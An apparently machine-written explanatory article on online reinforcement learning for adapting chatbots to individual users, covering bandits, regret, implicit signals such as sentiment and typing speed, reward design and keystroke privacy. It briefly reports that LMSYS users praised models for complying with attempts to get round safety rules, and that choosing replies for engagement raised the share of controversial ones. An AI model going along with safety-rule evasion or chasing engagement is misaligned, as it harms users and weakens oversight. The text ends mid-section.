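# Online reinforcement learning for adapting conversational agents to individual users

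## How an agent learns from one user during conversation

Online reinforcement learning is a way of training software while people use it. The software acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. A conversational agent, such as a chatbot or voice assistant, can use this method to adapt to one person, treating their likes, corrections or repeated questions as evidence about which replies suit them. Most such agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Often the language model stays fixed, and a much smaller learner decides how to use it.

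### Once round the loop

A maths tutor built on a language model might serve one student and answer either briefly or step by step. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) studied a larger version of this choice, with six teaching styles that included a concise cheat-sheet and a patient step-by-step coach. They point out that the same person may want a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a computation, so the tutor cannot settle on one style for every question.

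Suppose a student asks a tutoring agent how to integrate $x e^x$. The agent reads the message and its record of earlier exchanges, and classifies the message as a computation question. On questions of this kind, the student has so far liked three of five step-by-step answers and one of two short answers. The agent picks the step-by-step format, the language model writes the answer, and the student presses dislike. The estimated like rate for step-by-step answers falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so the two formats are tied for the next computation question.

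In that exchange, the state $x_t$, sometimes called the context, is the information the agent has at turn $t$, which consists of the new message and some summary of the history. The action $a_t$ is the agent's choice, here short or step-by-step. The reward $r_t$ is the number the agent tries to increase. The tutor scores a like as 1 and a dislike as 0, but a reward can also use implicit signals, which are behaviour the system records without asking for a judgement, such as typing speed. The policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

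The per-user model consists of the stored quantities that differ from one user to the next and that feedback updates. For the tutor it is a small table of estimates $q(x,a)$, one for each kind of question and each format. After every reward the tutor applies

$$q(x_t,a_t) \leftarrow q(x_t,a_t) + \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl[r_t - q(x_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

where $n$ counts how often it has used that format for that kind of question, the present turn included. With $n = 6$ and $r_t = 0$, this gives the fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

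A table soon grows too large, so practical systems usually keep a preference vector $\theta$, a list of weights on features of the situation and the action. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a learner of this type, called FABLE, around a frozen agent. FABLE reduces each request to a task type and four numbers, for risk, ambiguity, need for memory and need for more information. The surrounding system removes any action that the agent lacks the permissions or tools to perform. FABLE then chooses among the rest by Thompson sampling, in which it draws one plausible set of preferences from its current estimates and picks the best action under those preferences. The agent carries out the action, and FABLE updates that user's $\theta$ using a single feedback number between −1 and 1.

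Regret measures how well such a learner does. It is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best available action every time:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\mu(x_t,a_t^{*}) - \mu(x_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the expected reward and $a_t^{*}$ the best action in that state. Suppose the student would like 80% of step-by-step answers to computation questions and 50% of short ones. Each short answer then costs 0.3 on average, and a tutor that gives four of them has a regret of 1.2.

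Nobody can compute this figure for a real student, because it requires the approval rates that the tutor is trying to learn. Puech and colleagues could compute it because they used a language model to simulate each student and estimated how much that student valued every style on every question. Each student chose between two answers at a time, so the regret of a turn is the sum of both answers' shortfalls. Starting with no preference data, their learner removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that came from showing random pairs, when tested on students and topics not used in its design.

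### Why the agent sees only one reward

The dislike lowered the tutor's estimate for step-by-step answers but left its estimate for short answers unchanged, because the tutor didn't observe how the student would have reacted to a short one. Offering a short answer afterwards wouldn't reveal this either, since the student has already read the solution. Ordinary supervised learning provides the right answer with every training example, but here the agent only gets a score for the answer it gave.

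An early mistake can therefore persist. If the first short answer happens to fail, its estimate drops to zero, and a tutor that always picks the higher estimate may never offer another short answer, leaving the error uncorrected. To avoid this, the agent has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action partly to learn about it, even though another currently looks better. Showing two answers side by side, as Puech and colleagues did, compares them directly but leaves the other four styles untested on that question.

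The more options a learner has, the less evidence it gets about each one. In the main FABLE experiment, each action combined one of two memory settings, one of three ways of gathering information and one of three response styles, making 18 possible combinations. The learner received one number for the whole combination it used, so a low number might reflect an unwanted clarifying question or a long-winded reply. Jin and colleagues therefore calculated each combination's score from its parts and pairs of parts, so that evidence against clarifying questions carries over to every combination that includes one. Compared with learning the 18 separately, this raised a measure of fit to the user's preferred verbosity from 0.695 to 0.717. The gain is small, though its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and the experiment did not establish any effect on task success.

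### Contextual bandits and full reinforcement learning

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which the agent sees a situation, picks one action and observes the reward of that action only. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The learner judges each turn alone. Full reinforcement learning also takes into account that an action changes later turns. It adds a transition rule $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$, and the agent tries to maximise

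$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ only the present reward matters, which is the bandit's objective.

The bandit assumption, that an agent's choices don't affect the situations it faces later, almost never strictly holds in conversation, because each message replies to the last. How much an agent loses by ignoring this depends on how soon the effects of its answers appear. A tutor learning which format a student prefers probably loses little, because the student reacts within a message or two. But if a step-by-step answer today would let the student manage with short answers next week, a bandit that scores only today's reaction gives that benefit no weight.

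den Hengst, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialogue Management*, considered contextual bandits unsuitable for conversation on such grounds: rewards are sparse and the turns form a sequence. Their system asked about a user's requirements and then recommended a restaurant, a laptop or a financial product. It earned 20 points for a correct recommendation and lost one for every turn. Asking about the price range costs a point at once and pays off only if the later recommendation succeeds, so a learner that judged the question by its immediate reward would see a pure loss.

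That argument still holds for the task they studied, but the small learner now makes a different decision. In the newer systems, the language model conducts the conversation, and the bandit chooses something whose effect shows quickly, such as the style of an answer. Designers can also make each round longer, as in the FABLE experiment, which counted all the turns of a customer-service task as one round. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) uses bandit methods even for an exchange of several steps in which each answer becomes part of the next context. The reward at each step is the user's judgment of whether they are satisfied.

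Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) note in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that bandits have simpler algorithms and need less computing. When an agent learns from one person, the amount of data probably matters more. Den Hengst and colleagues used 4,000 simulated dialogues for each training run. Each FABLE run had only 20 learning tasks, split between two user profiles, in one field of customer service such as airlines or retail. A student in the tutoring study asked 24 questions.

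Free conversation is harder still. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) describe MILABOT, a system for small talk on Amazon's Alexa devices. A full model of such talk would have to predict the user's next utterance, which they judged about as difficult as finding a good reply, and it would need a reward for every turn. They settled for a coarse model with 60 states, which recorded ten types of utterance, three levels of sentiment and whether the user's words were generic. They still used 499,757 recorded transitions to train and test it, more than any one student will supply. A bandit is the reasonable choice for learning one user's preferences when feedback comes promptly, but planning across many turns generally requires other people's data or a simulator.

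### Per-user learning, shared training and memory

The phrase "learning from users" covers quite different mechanisms. In online per-user learning, one person's rewards change quantities that affect only that person's replies. The tutor and FABLE both work this way.

The best-documented live systems instead train one shared model on feedback from many users and serve it to all of them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions users accept or reject, and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*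 (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports the same approach for Cursor's coding agent, with new versions released as often as every five hours. In a live comparison of versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

These results come from real users, but they are averages. A programmer who rejects every long suggestion changes the shared model only slightly, and that change applies to everyone. When users' preferences conflict, pooling their feedback can cancel those preferences out. Jin and colleagues tested this with two synthetic profiles, one with a preference for concise replies and one with a preference for explanation. On the measure of fit to preferred verbosity, a learner that pooled both profiles scored 0.481, separate learners scored 0.579, and the agent with no learner scored 0.435. The separate learners' results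 varied considerably between runs, and the experimenters had built the conflict into the profiles, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary users.

An agent can also learn online about one user without a reward, by storing facts about the user in a memory and supplying them to the language model. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks a question when a request is ambiguous and its memory holds nothing relevant, then acts, then revises the memory if the user corrects it. A user who says "Actually, I like Sprite most now" gets Sprite next time instead of Coke. One such correction can convey as much as many likes. But if a student skims long answers and never complains, the memory records nothing, whereas a reward built from implicit signals could reflect the skimming.

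A system can also combine reward and memory. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep a memory of limited size, with a high reward when the memory is useful for the user's final query. This reward improves the model's general ability to keep notes. The notes differ from user to user, but the system does not use a user's likes to train a model of that user.

### What the agent can adapt

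The simplest way to adapt an agent is to change its style settings. Puech and colleagues switch between system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. FABLE appends a fixed instruction for the chosen action. Because these changes are written instructions, anyone can read and reverse them.

An agent can also learn which memories to retrieve. In *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026), the action is a selection of records from the user's history, which a frozen language model reads before it answers. An agent can also adapt how it uses tools and gathers information. FABLE, for example, learns whether to proceed as normal, verify first or ask for missing details. Chen and colleagues apply learning to the choice between several language models.

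The deepest change is to the language model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates them using whatever follows each reply. A separate judge model reads the user's next message and scores the reply +1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint that guides the update word by word. With simulated users from different professions, the model came to match individual preferences within about 10.3 sessions. Updating the weights does not necessarily tailor the model to one user, because the training server can take in several users' conversations at once.

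### From dialogue managers to language-model agents

Early dialogue systems followed hand-written rules. Researchers later used reinforcement learning to train a policy for the dialogue manager, the part that chooses the next move. Because speech recognisers mishear, they usually modelled the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system tracks the probability of each thing the user might want. In 2017, MILABOT used one policy for all users to choose among candidate replies from 22 response models. That policy was trained on ratings from paid raters and scores from Alexa users. In 2019, den Hengst and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a policy to the kind of user. One gave a single policy a description of the user. The other trained separate policies for laypeople and experts, which keeps conflicting habits apart but leaves each policy with less data. Which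 scored higher depended on the learning algorithm. With GP-SARSA, a data-efficient algorithm, separate policies averaged 6.03 points per dialogue and the single policy averaged 5.38. With a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, separate policies averaged 6.35, the single policy 7.09, and a version with no information about the user 7.28. All the users were simulated, and the policies adapted to groups rather than individuals.

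Language models could already converse in almost any style, so attention moved to steering them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a fixed collection of real users' conversations and left a continually updating model to future work. Work on the online loop followed in 2026, with the revisable memory of Liang and colleagues in February, OpenClaw-RL in March, FABLE in August and the tutoring study in October. Strangers talked to MILABOT at home, whereas OpenClaw-RL, FABLE and the tutoring study all measured personalisation on simulated users, so in that respect the evidence has become weaker. Puech and colleagues did check their simulation against human judgement, though the judges were two of the researchers, not students choosing answers for their own use. The two guessed which answer a described student would prefer in 204 comparisons. The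 simulated student agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time.

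## What likes, typing speed, sentiment and engagement say about a user

The student in the tutoring example pressed dislike as soon as an answer failed. Most users don't rate answers, so an agent that learns from ordinary conversation has to use behaviour whose meaning is less certain. The value of each kind of behaviour depends on how often it occurs, what else can cause it, and whether it agrees with users' own judgements of the answers. Agreement is the hardest to establish because users seldom give those judgements.

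### Likes, dislikes and ratings

A like or dislike needs less interpretation than any other signal, because it refers to one answer and the user means it as a judgement. But users rarely give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant for Google's own programmers. A random sample of 372 programmers sent about 36,000 messages and voted on about 200 answers, or 0.6% of turns. Those votes came from only about 120 conversations, so at least about two thirds of the programmers never voted. A shared model can learn from the votes of thousands of people, but a per-user model would have no votes to learn from for most users at this rate.

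*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give thumbs ratings. Asking for ratings more often is not an easy fix, because earlier evidence cited in the paper suggests that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction.

Users who rate their conversations are not a random sample of all users. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) studied an experimental agent at Amazon that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation, and 307 of 760 users gave one. The agent had also offered to tell a story about a party. Users who accepted were more likely to rate the conversation than those who declined (44% versus 32%), and their average rating was higher (3.63 versus 3.00). Because users chose whether to hear the story, it may have improved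 the conversation or attracted people who were already enjoying it. Either way, an average of the submitted ratings gives extra weight to users who are more willing to rate.

The story also contained questions, such as whether the user sympathises with other people's feelings, which the researchers used to score agreeableness and extraversion. More agreeable users gave higher ratings. The effect was statistically significant, but the two traits together explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings. The true link with agreeableness may be somewhat stronger, since the story had only two questions about it and people's answers to them were not very consistent in a pilot study.

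For an agent that learns about one person, a generous or harsh rating style matters little by itself. A student who presses like readily raises the agent's estimates for both step-by-step and short answers, so their ranking stays the same. The ratings become misleading when the agent compares that student with others, or when the student votes only in certain moods. If someone presses dislike when annoyed but never presses like when pleased, the formats they saw on bad days will look worse than they are.

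A like doesn't measure an answer's accuracy. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

### Corrections, repeated questions and thanks

A user's next message offers some evidence about the last answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts this evidence into five kinds: praising the answer, rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly testing and comparing models, while WildChat users had free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs.

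More than half of the messages at later turns contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. This frequency depends on a broad definition of feedback, which counts even a neutrally worded request to label a plot's y-axis as negative. The LMSYS conversations also overstate how common feedback is, because other researchers had selected them for containing it.

This feedback is also hard to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but even people don't fully agree on the labels.

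Even praise can be misleading, because users may praise a model for opposite kinds of behaviour. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and users praised the model for complying. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were thanking the model for doing a hard task well.

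Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, once using the complaint and once using only the original request, and trained two smaller models on the results. Training on the complaint-based rewrites gave better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely. In their subtitle, they describe user feedback as "noisy as a learning signal".

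Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute that conclusion in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 real complaints and had two models revise the criticised answers, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then had a language model judge the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge saw the request but not the complaint, and it preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If judges overlook such fixes, some of the noise that Liu and colleagues measured may come from the evaluation.

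The exact size of the benefit in real chats is uncertain because another language model judged whether each revision had resolved the issue, and on real complaints it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evidence is firmer for answers to which the researchers had deliberately added errors. For those, kappa was 0.81, and simulated feedback raised the smaller model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

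Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which a language model judged to be 47.9% of the total. Some of the rest expressed personal preferences, as when a user who had asked for a pasta recipe added that it should be vegan. Such messages are noise when training a shared model, but they may be the most useful feedback for adapting a model to one user.

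These studies inferred satisfaction from text. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such an answer. The researchers tested how well classifiers could identify those messages, using a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best classifier that read only the user's message scored 33.1%, one that read only the assistant's answer scored 32.0%, and one that read both scored 33.0%. Reading the user's next message as well as the answer thus raised the score by only one percentage point.

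Some methods did better when they could compare the message with the user's previous one. The result for one method that looks for unusual messages rose from 20.0% to 32.8%. In one example, a user asked for an Instagram biography for a watch shop, then replied to the answer with the single word "SHORTER". That message contains little information by itself, but the abrupt change from a full request is part of the evidence. The study's 107 conversations are too few to show how well this would work for any particular person.

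A next message without an obvious complaint is therefore poor evidence that the user was satisfied.

### Sentiment and laughter

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a message, as a classifier estimates it. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) already used it as a reward in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots and computed several rewards from the text. A model trained on tweets predicted which emojis would suit the user's message, and a weighted sum of those predictions gave the sentiment score. The researchers measured laughter by counting strings such as "ha". They also rewarded shifts from negative to positive sentiment, the number of words the user typed, the length of the conversation, similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply, and questions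 from the bot.

They trained separate bots on individual rewards and asked new users to rate them. A follow-up paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), repeated the comparison with more data and a simpler base model. Each score below is the sum of five ratings from 1 to 7.

| What the training rewarded | First experiment | Follow-up |
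|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Up and down votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Nothing (the base model alone) | 18.59 | 16.03 |

In the first experiment, learning from sentiment seemed to work better than learning from votes, and the researchers concluded that implicit signals were the more scalable way to learn. In the follow-up, the two performed about equally well. The margins of error are about two points, so neither comparison is conclusive. In both experiments, people rated the base model above every bot that had learned from a signal. The training method may be partly responsible, since the trained bots repeated themselves more. The bots also had few votes to learn from, even though the instructions encouraged voting, and laughter was extremely rare.

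In the follow-up, the researchers tested this more directly by computing 30 candidate rewards and comparing their values for replies that users had voted up, voted down or left alone. Users' sentiment and laughter were higher after upvoted replies, but conversation length was not. This is useful evidence that sentiment correlates with explicit judgement, but the chat window showed users the classifier's estimate of their mood beside the voting buttons, which may have influenced both their sentiment and their votes.

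More recently, Nam and colleagues used a language model to score the sentiment of every message programmers sent at work after an answer from Google's coding assistant. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive. Over nine weeks, each programmer gave an average of roughly eight such signals, nearly all negative, compared with about half a vote.

Votes and sentiment scores were significantly associated, but only 32 turns had both a vote and a non-neutral score, which is too few to show how reliable sentiment is for any one person. Separately, two of the researchers labelled the sentiment of 150 messages, and the software matched their labels for 85% of negative messages and 69% of positive ones. This tests whether the software classifies tone as another person would, which is easier than detecting whether the programmer was satisfied.

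A user's messages can also sound negative for reasons other than the assistant. Programmers often paste error messages, and the software at first misclassified many of these as anger. The researchers fixed this by separating the programmer's own words from the pasted text, but they could not distinguish annoyance with the assistant from annoyance with a deadline. Similarly, a student who writes "I hate integrals" may be happy with the tutor.

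### Message length, session length and return visits

Engagement can be measured for every user, since everyone writes messages of some length and eventually leaves. The usual reasoning is that people spend more time on things they value. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested this on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. They labelled a reply as good if the user's next message had at least 20 words, then trained a classifier to predict this label and used it to choose the best of 20 candidate replies.

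Paid judges preferred the chosen replies to BlenderBot's usual ones by 12 percentage points, counting wins minus losses. When the threshold for the user's next message was lowered to five words, the lead fell to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. A classifier that predicted only whether the user would reply at all gave no improvement. Longer user messages therefore tend to follow better replies, at least on average across many people. But the judges were outsiders comparing single replies, and the researchers acknowledge that a long message may be a tirade. Choosing replies to keep the user talking also raised the share of controversial ones from 17% to 24.5%.

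The meaning of session length depends on what the user came to do. In Google's coding assistant, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A programmer whose problem persists has to keep asking. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), a study of persuasive teaching, found that more turns in a chat correlated with greater motivation to act on the material (rank correlation 0.60). A short session with the maths tutor is ambiguous, because a student who leaves after one answer may have understood it or given up.

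Return visits come closer to showing lasting value, but they arrive late. Nam and colleagues compared programmers' average sentiment over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the following four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. Even a perfect record of return visits would give the agent only one observation for a month of answers, and it wouldn't show which answers mattered.

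Time spent on a single answer is a more specific signal. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements and, through webcams, eye movements while 59 paid workers read answers from language models. For 695 pairs of answers shown side by side, software that used only the text correctly predicted the worker's preference about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. The real gain is probably smaller, because they chose the 50 most useful measurements using the full dataset before testing on parts of it. Some workers read steadily to the end, some went back over earlier passages, and some barely read at all. The mouse followed the eyes closely only when an answer was long enough to need scrolling.

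### Typing speed and reply delay

Typing speed is the number of characters in a message divided by the time taken to compose it. If a student writes 60 characters in 20 seconds, the speed is three characters a second. If a phone call interrupts them for ten seconds, it falls to two. Designers must decide when composing begins, whether to count deleted characters, and how to handle pasted text, dictation and predictive keyboards, any of which can make the figure meaningless.

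The device has a large effect on typing speed. In *KeySense* (2026), people typing with ten fingers on a touchscreen reached 28.6 words a minute by the end of the study, while expert typists on ordinary keyboards in earlier work averaged 82.6. Skill accounts for part of that gap, and the touchscreen users were still getting faster with practice. Age, a tremor, an assistive keyboard or writing in a second language can also change a person's speed. The subject can too, because people slow down to think. A pause may reflect extra mental effort or closer concentration, as *TypeShift* (2021) notes, and neither means the last answer was bad.

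There is some evidence that emotion affects typing. In *The influence of emotion on keyboard typing*, people typed a fixed text after seeing pictures chosen to provoke different feelings. Emotion affected how long they held each key, the gaps between keys and their accuracy. Lee, Tsui and Hsiao (2015), in *The Influence of Emotion on Keyboard Typing*, ran a similar experiment with sounds and found that arousal (how stirred up a person is) changed how long people held the keys. In the picture experiment, hold time had depended more on whether the feeling was pleasant. A short key press therefore doesn't identify a particular emotion, and an excited user may type like an angry one.

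The effects are also small. In the picture experiment, they were small compared with the differences between individuals. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* describes each correlation between emotion and a typing measure as small. *Keystroke Dynamics Patterns While Writing Positive and Negative Opinions* reports that such measures are not stable over time, so even a baseline drawn from the user's own past needs regular updating.

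There is very little evidence that typing speed predicts satisfaction with an answer, so rewarding an agent when its user types fast is currently a guess. The experiments above provoked emotion with pictures and sounds, not with a chatbot's replies. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) has the closest data, with both keystrokes and satisfaction ratings for 1,270 questions from 40 people. It used the keystrokes to estimate how much each person knew about the topic and did not report whether typing predicted the ratings.

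Reply delay, the time from the agent's answer to the user's next message, is similarly ambiguous because it includes reading, thinking, typing and anything else the user does in between. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, people who took longer to reply wrote longer messages (correlation 0.47) and reported slightly more trust in the system (0.40). Both results come from exploratory tests without correction for multiple comparisons, so the link with trust may be due to chance. Neither result supports the common assumption that a slow reply means an unhappy user.

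### Separating the user's habits from the quality of the answer

Many of these signals are better at describing the person than at judging the last answer. The difference is easier to see if one writes a signal at turn $t$, such as typing speed, as a sum:

$$s_t = h + d_t + c\,g_t + e_t.$$

Here $h$ is the user's usual level, $d_t$ is the effect of the device and situation, $g_t$ is how good the user found the answer, $c$ is how strongly the signal responds to $g_t$, and $e_t$ is everything else. Evidence about $h$ belongs in the state, where it helps the agent decide what to try, while only the part of the signal that depends on $g_t$ belongs in the reward. For typing speed, no study has shown that $c$ differs from zero.

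Park and colleagues used typing to estimate a user's expertise. Before each answer, their system gave a language model the text of the question and the timing of each word, and asked it to rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale. People who reported more expertise typed technical terms faster and more evenly. The model's estimates differed from users' own ratings by an average of 0.488 points with text alone, 0.790 with timing alone, and 0.398 with both.

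The fall in error from 0.488 to 0.398 is the fairer measure of what keystrokes contribute. The reported 65.7% reduction overstates the improvement because it is relative to the best earlier method, whose error of 1.162 is worse than guessing "novice" every time. That guess would have an error of about 0.95 across the dataset, since about half of the questions came from people who called themselves novices on the topic. Each estimate also relied on ten earlier questions for which the same user had stated their expertise, so a new user would have to state theirs for ten questions first.

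Adapting answers to users' self-reported expertise raised satisfaction from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. This supports asking users what they know, but the experiment did not test whether adapting answers to expertise inferred from typing would satisfy them as much.

The agent can turn a signal into a reward by subtracting the user's own average, which removes $h$. Saito and colleagues saw some methods improve when they could compare a message with the previous one, which is consistent with this approach. Subtraction does not remove $d_t$, however. Suppose the student types 220 characters a minute on a laptop and 130 on a phone, and the tutor tends to give short answers on the phone because the screen is small. Slow typing will coincide with short answers, so a learner that treats speed as approval will wrongly count short answers as disliked. Keeping a separate average for each device would prevent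 this mistake, but each average would be based on even less data.

### The privacy cost of recording keystrokes and emotion

A detailed record of how someone types can reveal much more about them. Keystroke timing can help confirm a person's identity and predict emotion and mental effort, according to *TypeShift*. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023) describes a study that combined typing rhythm with wording and grammar to predict handedness, gender and native language, and got all three right for 55% of typed answers. Other researchers have tried to infer personality and lying from keystrokes in live chats. None of these inferences is reliable enough to treat as fact about an individual, but an agent could act on them anyway, and the user would have no obvious way to notice or correct an error.

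Keystroke logs can also contain words the user decided not to send. Park and colleagues' system records each key, including backspaces, and when it was pressed and released. If someone types something private about their health, deletes it and asks a general question instead, such a log still contains the deleted text. Removing the user's name gives limited protection, since typing rhythm can also identify people.

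Sentiment scores raise a different concern because they let a system build up a dated record of the user's moods, which the user did not choose by sending the messages. *Towards Understanding Emotions for Engaged Mental Health Conversations* (2024) concludes that messaging platforms can feasibly add emotion detection, and that its designers need to take particular care in mental health and crisis settings. In those settings, a false reading can do harm, and so can exposing a correct one.

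Designers can collect much less data than the studies did. Software on the user's device can calculate typing speed, compare it with that person's average and send only the difference, so the individual keystrokes never leave the device. Sentiment analysis needs the words of the message, but the system can delete each score after using it. Designers can also leave out keystroke timing altogether. Present evidence suggests this would make the agent only slightly worse at judging whether its last answer was good.

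## Turning noisy signals into a reward

The tutor updates its estimates using one number per answer, the reward. Most answers receive no vote, so the reward has to be calculated from the user's reply, including its tone, its length and whether it repeats the question. The designer has to decide how to combine these signals, and the tutor will then learn to maximize whatever the reward measures.

### From several signals to one number

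Suppose the tutor explains an integral step by step, and the student replies by asking the same question in other words. A classifier gives the reply a sentiment of −0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. That looks almost neutral, but this student's messages average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Relative to the student's own baseline, the reply scores

$$z = \frac{-0.10 - 0.10}{0.20} = -1,$$

or one standard deviation below normal. Dividing by the standard deviation puts sentiment, message length and other quantities on a common scale. To stop a single outburst from dominating, the designer can halve $z$ and cut the result off at −1 and 1, which gives −0.5 here. A repeated question either happens or doesn't, so it can simply count as −1.

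The tutor then takes a weighted average of the signals it has:

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,u_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $u_{i,t}$ is the scaled value of signal $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. With illustrative weights of 0.6 for the repeated question and 0.2 for sentiment, the reward is $(-0.6 - 0.1)/0.8 = -0.875$. Typing speed gets a weight of zero, since nobody has shown that it reflects satisfaction. Ideally a designer would set the other weights by checking how well each signal predicts explicit votes. One student rarely votes often enough for that, so the weights usually have to come from many users even when the preferences do not.

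The average does not show how much evidence went into it. If a slight change of tone is the only signal, it would move the estimate as far as a repeated question would. The tutor can avoid this by also recording the total weight, 0.8 in the example, and making smaller updates when that weight is low.

Many systems turn a noisy signal into a reward with a simple threshold. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) counted a visitor's rating of a robot as a success only if it was 6 or 7 out of 7. Ratings in their earlier field studies had run high, and counting a 5 would have made most encounters successes. Thresholds are easy to explain, but a fixed one ignores users' individual habits. If an answer counts as good only when the user replies with at least 20 words, no answer to a user who never writes more than ten will count as good.

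### When the user gives no feedback

A student who doesn't vote may have disliked the answer, liked it or overlooked the buttons. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) describes the same ambiguity in online advertising. A click is good evidence of interest, but a missing click may mean that the user disliked the advert or that the network lost the message. If the tutor scores every unrated answer as 0, most of its training data will be guesses about what a missing vote means.

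Leaving out turns without evidence is safer. It can work even for a student who votes mainly when annoyed, as long as the habit is the same for both formats. Suppose the student votes on half of the answers that fail and a tenth of those that succeed. If 70% of step-by-step answers and 50% of short ones succeed, the like rates among votes are 32% and 17%. Both rates are far below the true success rates, but step-by-step answers still rank higher because the voting habit divides the odds of a like by five for each format. The drawback is that most turns are discarded, since the student votes on only 22 of every 100 step-by-step answers and 30 of every 100 short ones.

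Most real users rate so few turns that leaving out the unrated ones would leave almost no data. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a new shopping assistant at Alibaba that suggests questions for shoppers to click. An earlier click-based method had used more than 20 million interaction records, which a new product doesn't have. The researchers therefore had a language model score each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound, and whether it added information. The reward was the product of the three scores, so a suggestion with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 earned nothing, whereas averaging would have given it 0.6.

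They also used conversations without clicks. The model generated several suggestions for each conversation, and the researchers trained it further on the conversations where the suggestions' judged quality varied most. In live traffic, shoppers placed 8.47% more orders than with a simpler reinforcement-learning version. This is good evidence that a judged reward can replace missing clicks when training a shared model. But the three scores measure how good a suggestion is in general, so a per-user model would learn little from them about one shopper's tastes.

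### Which choice earned the reward

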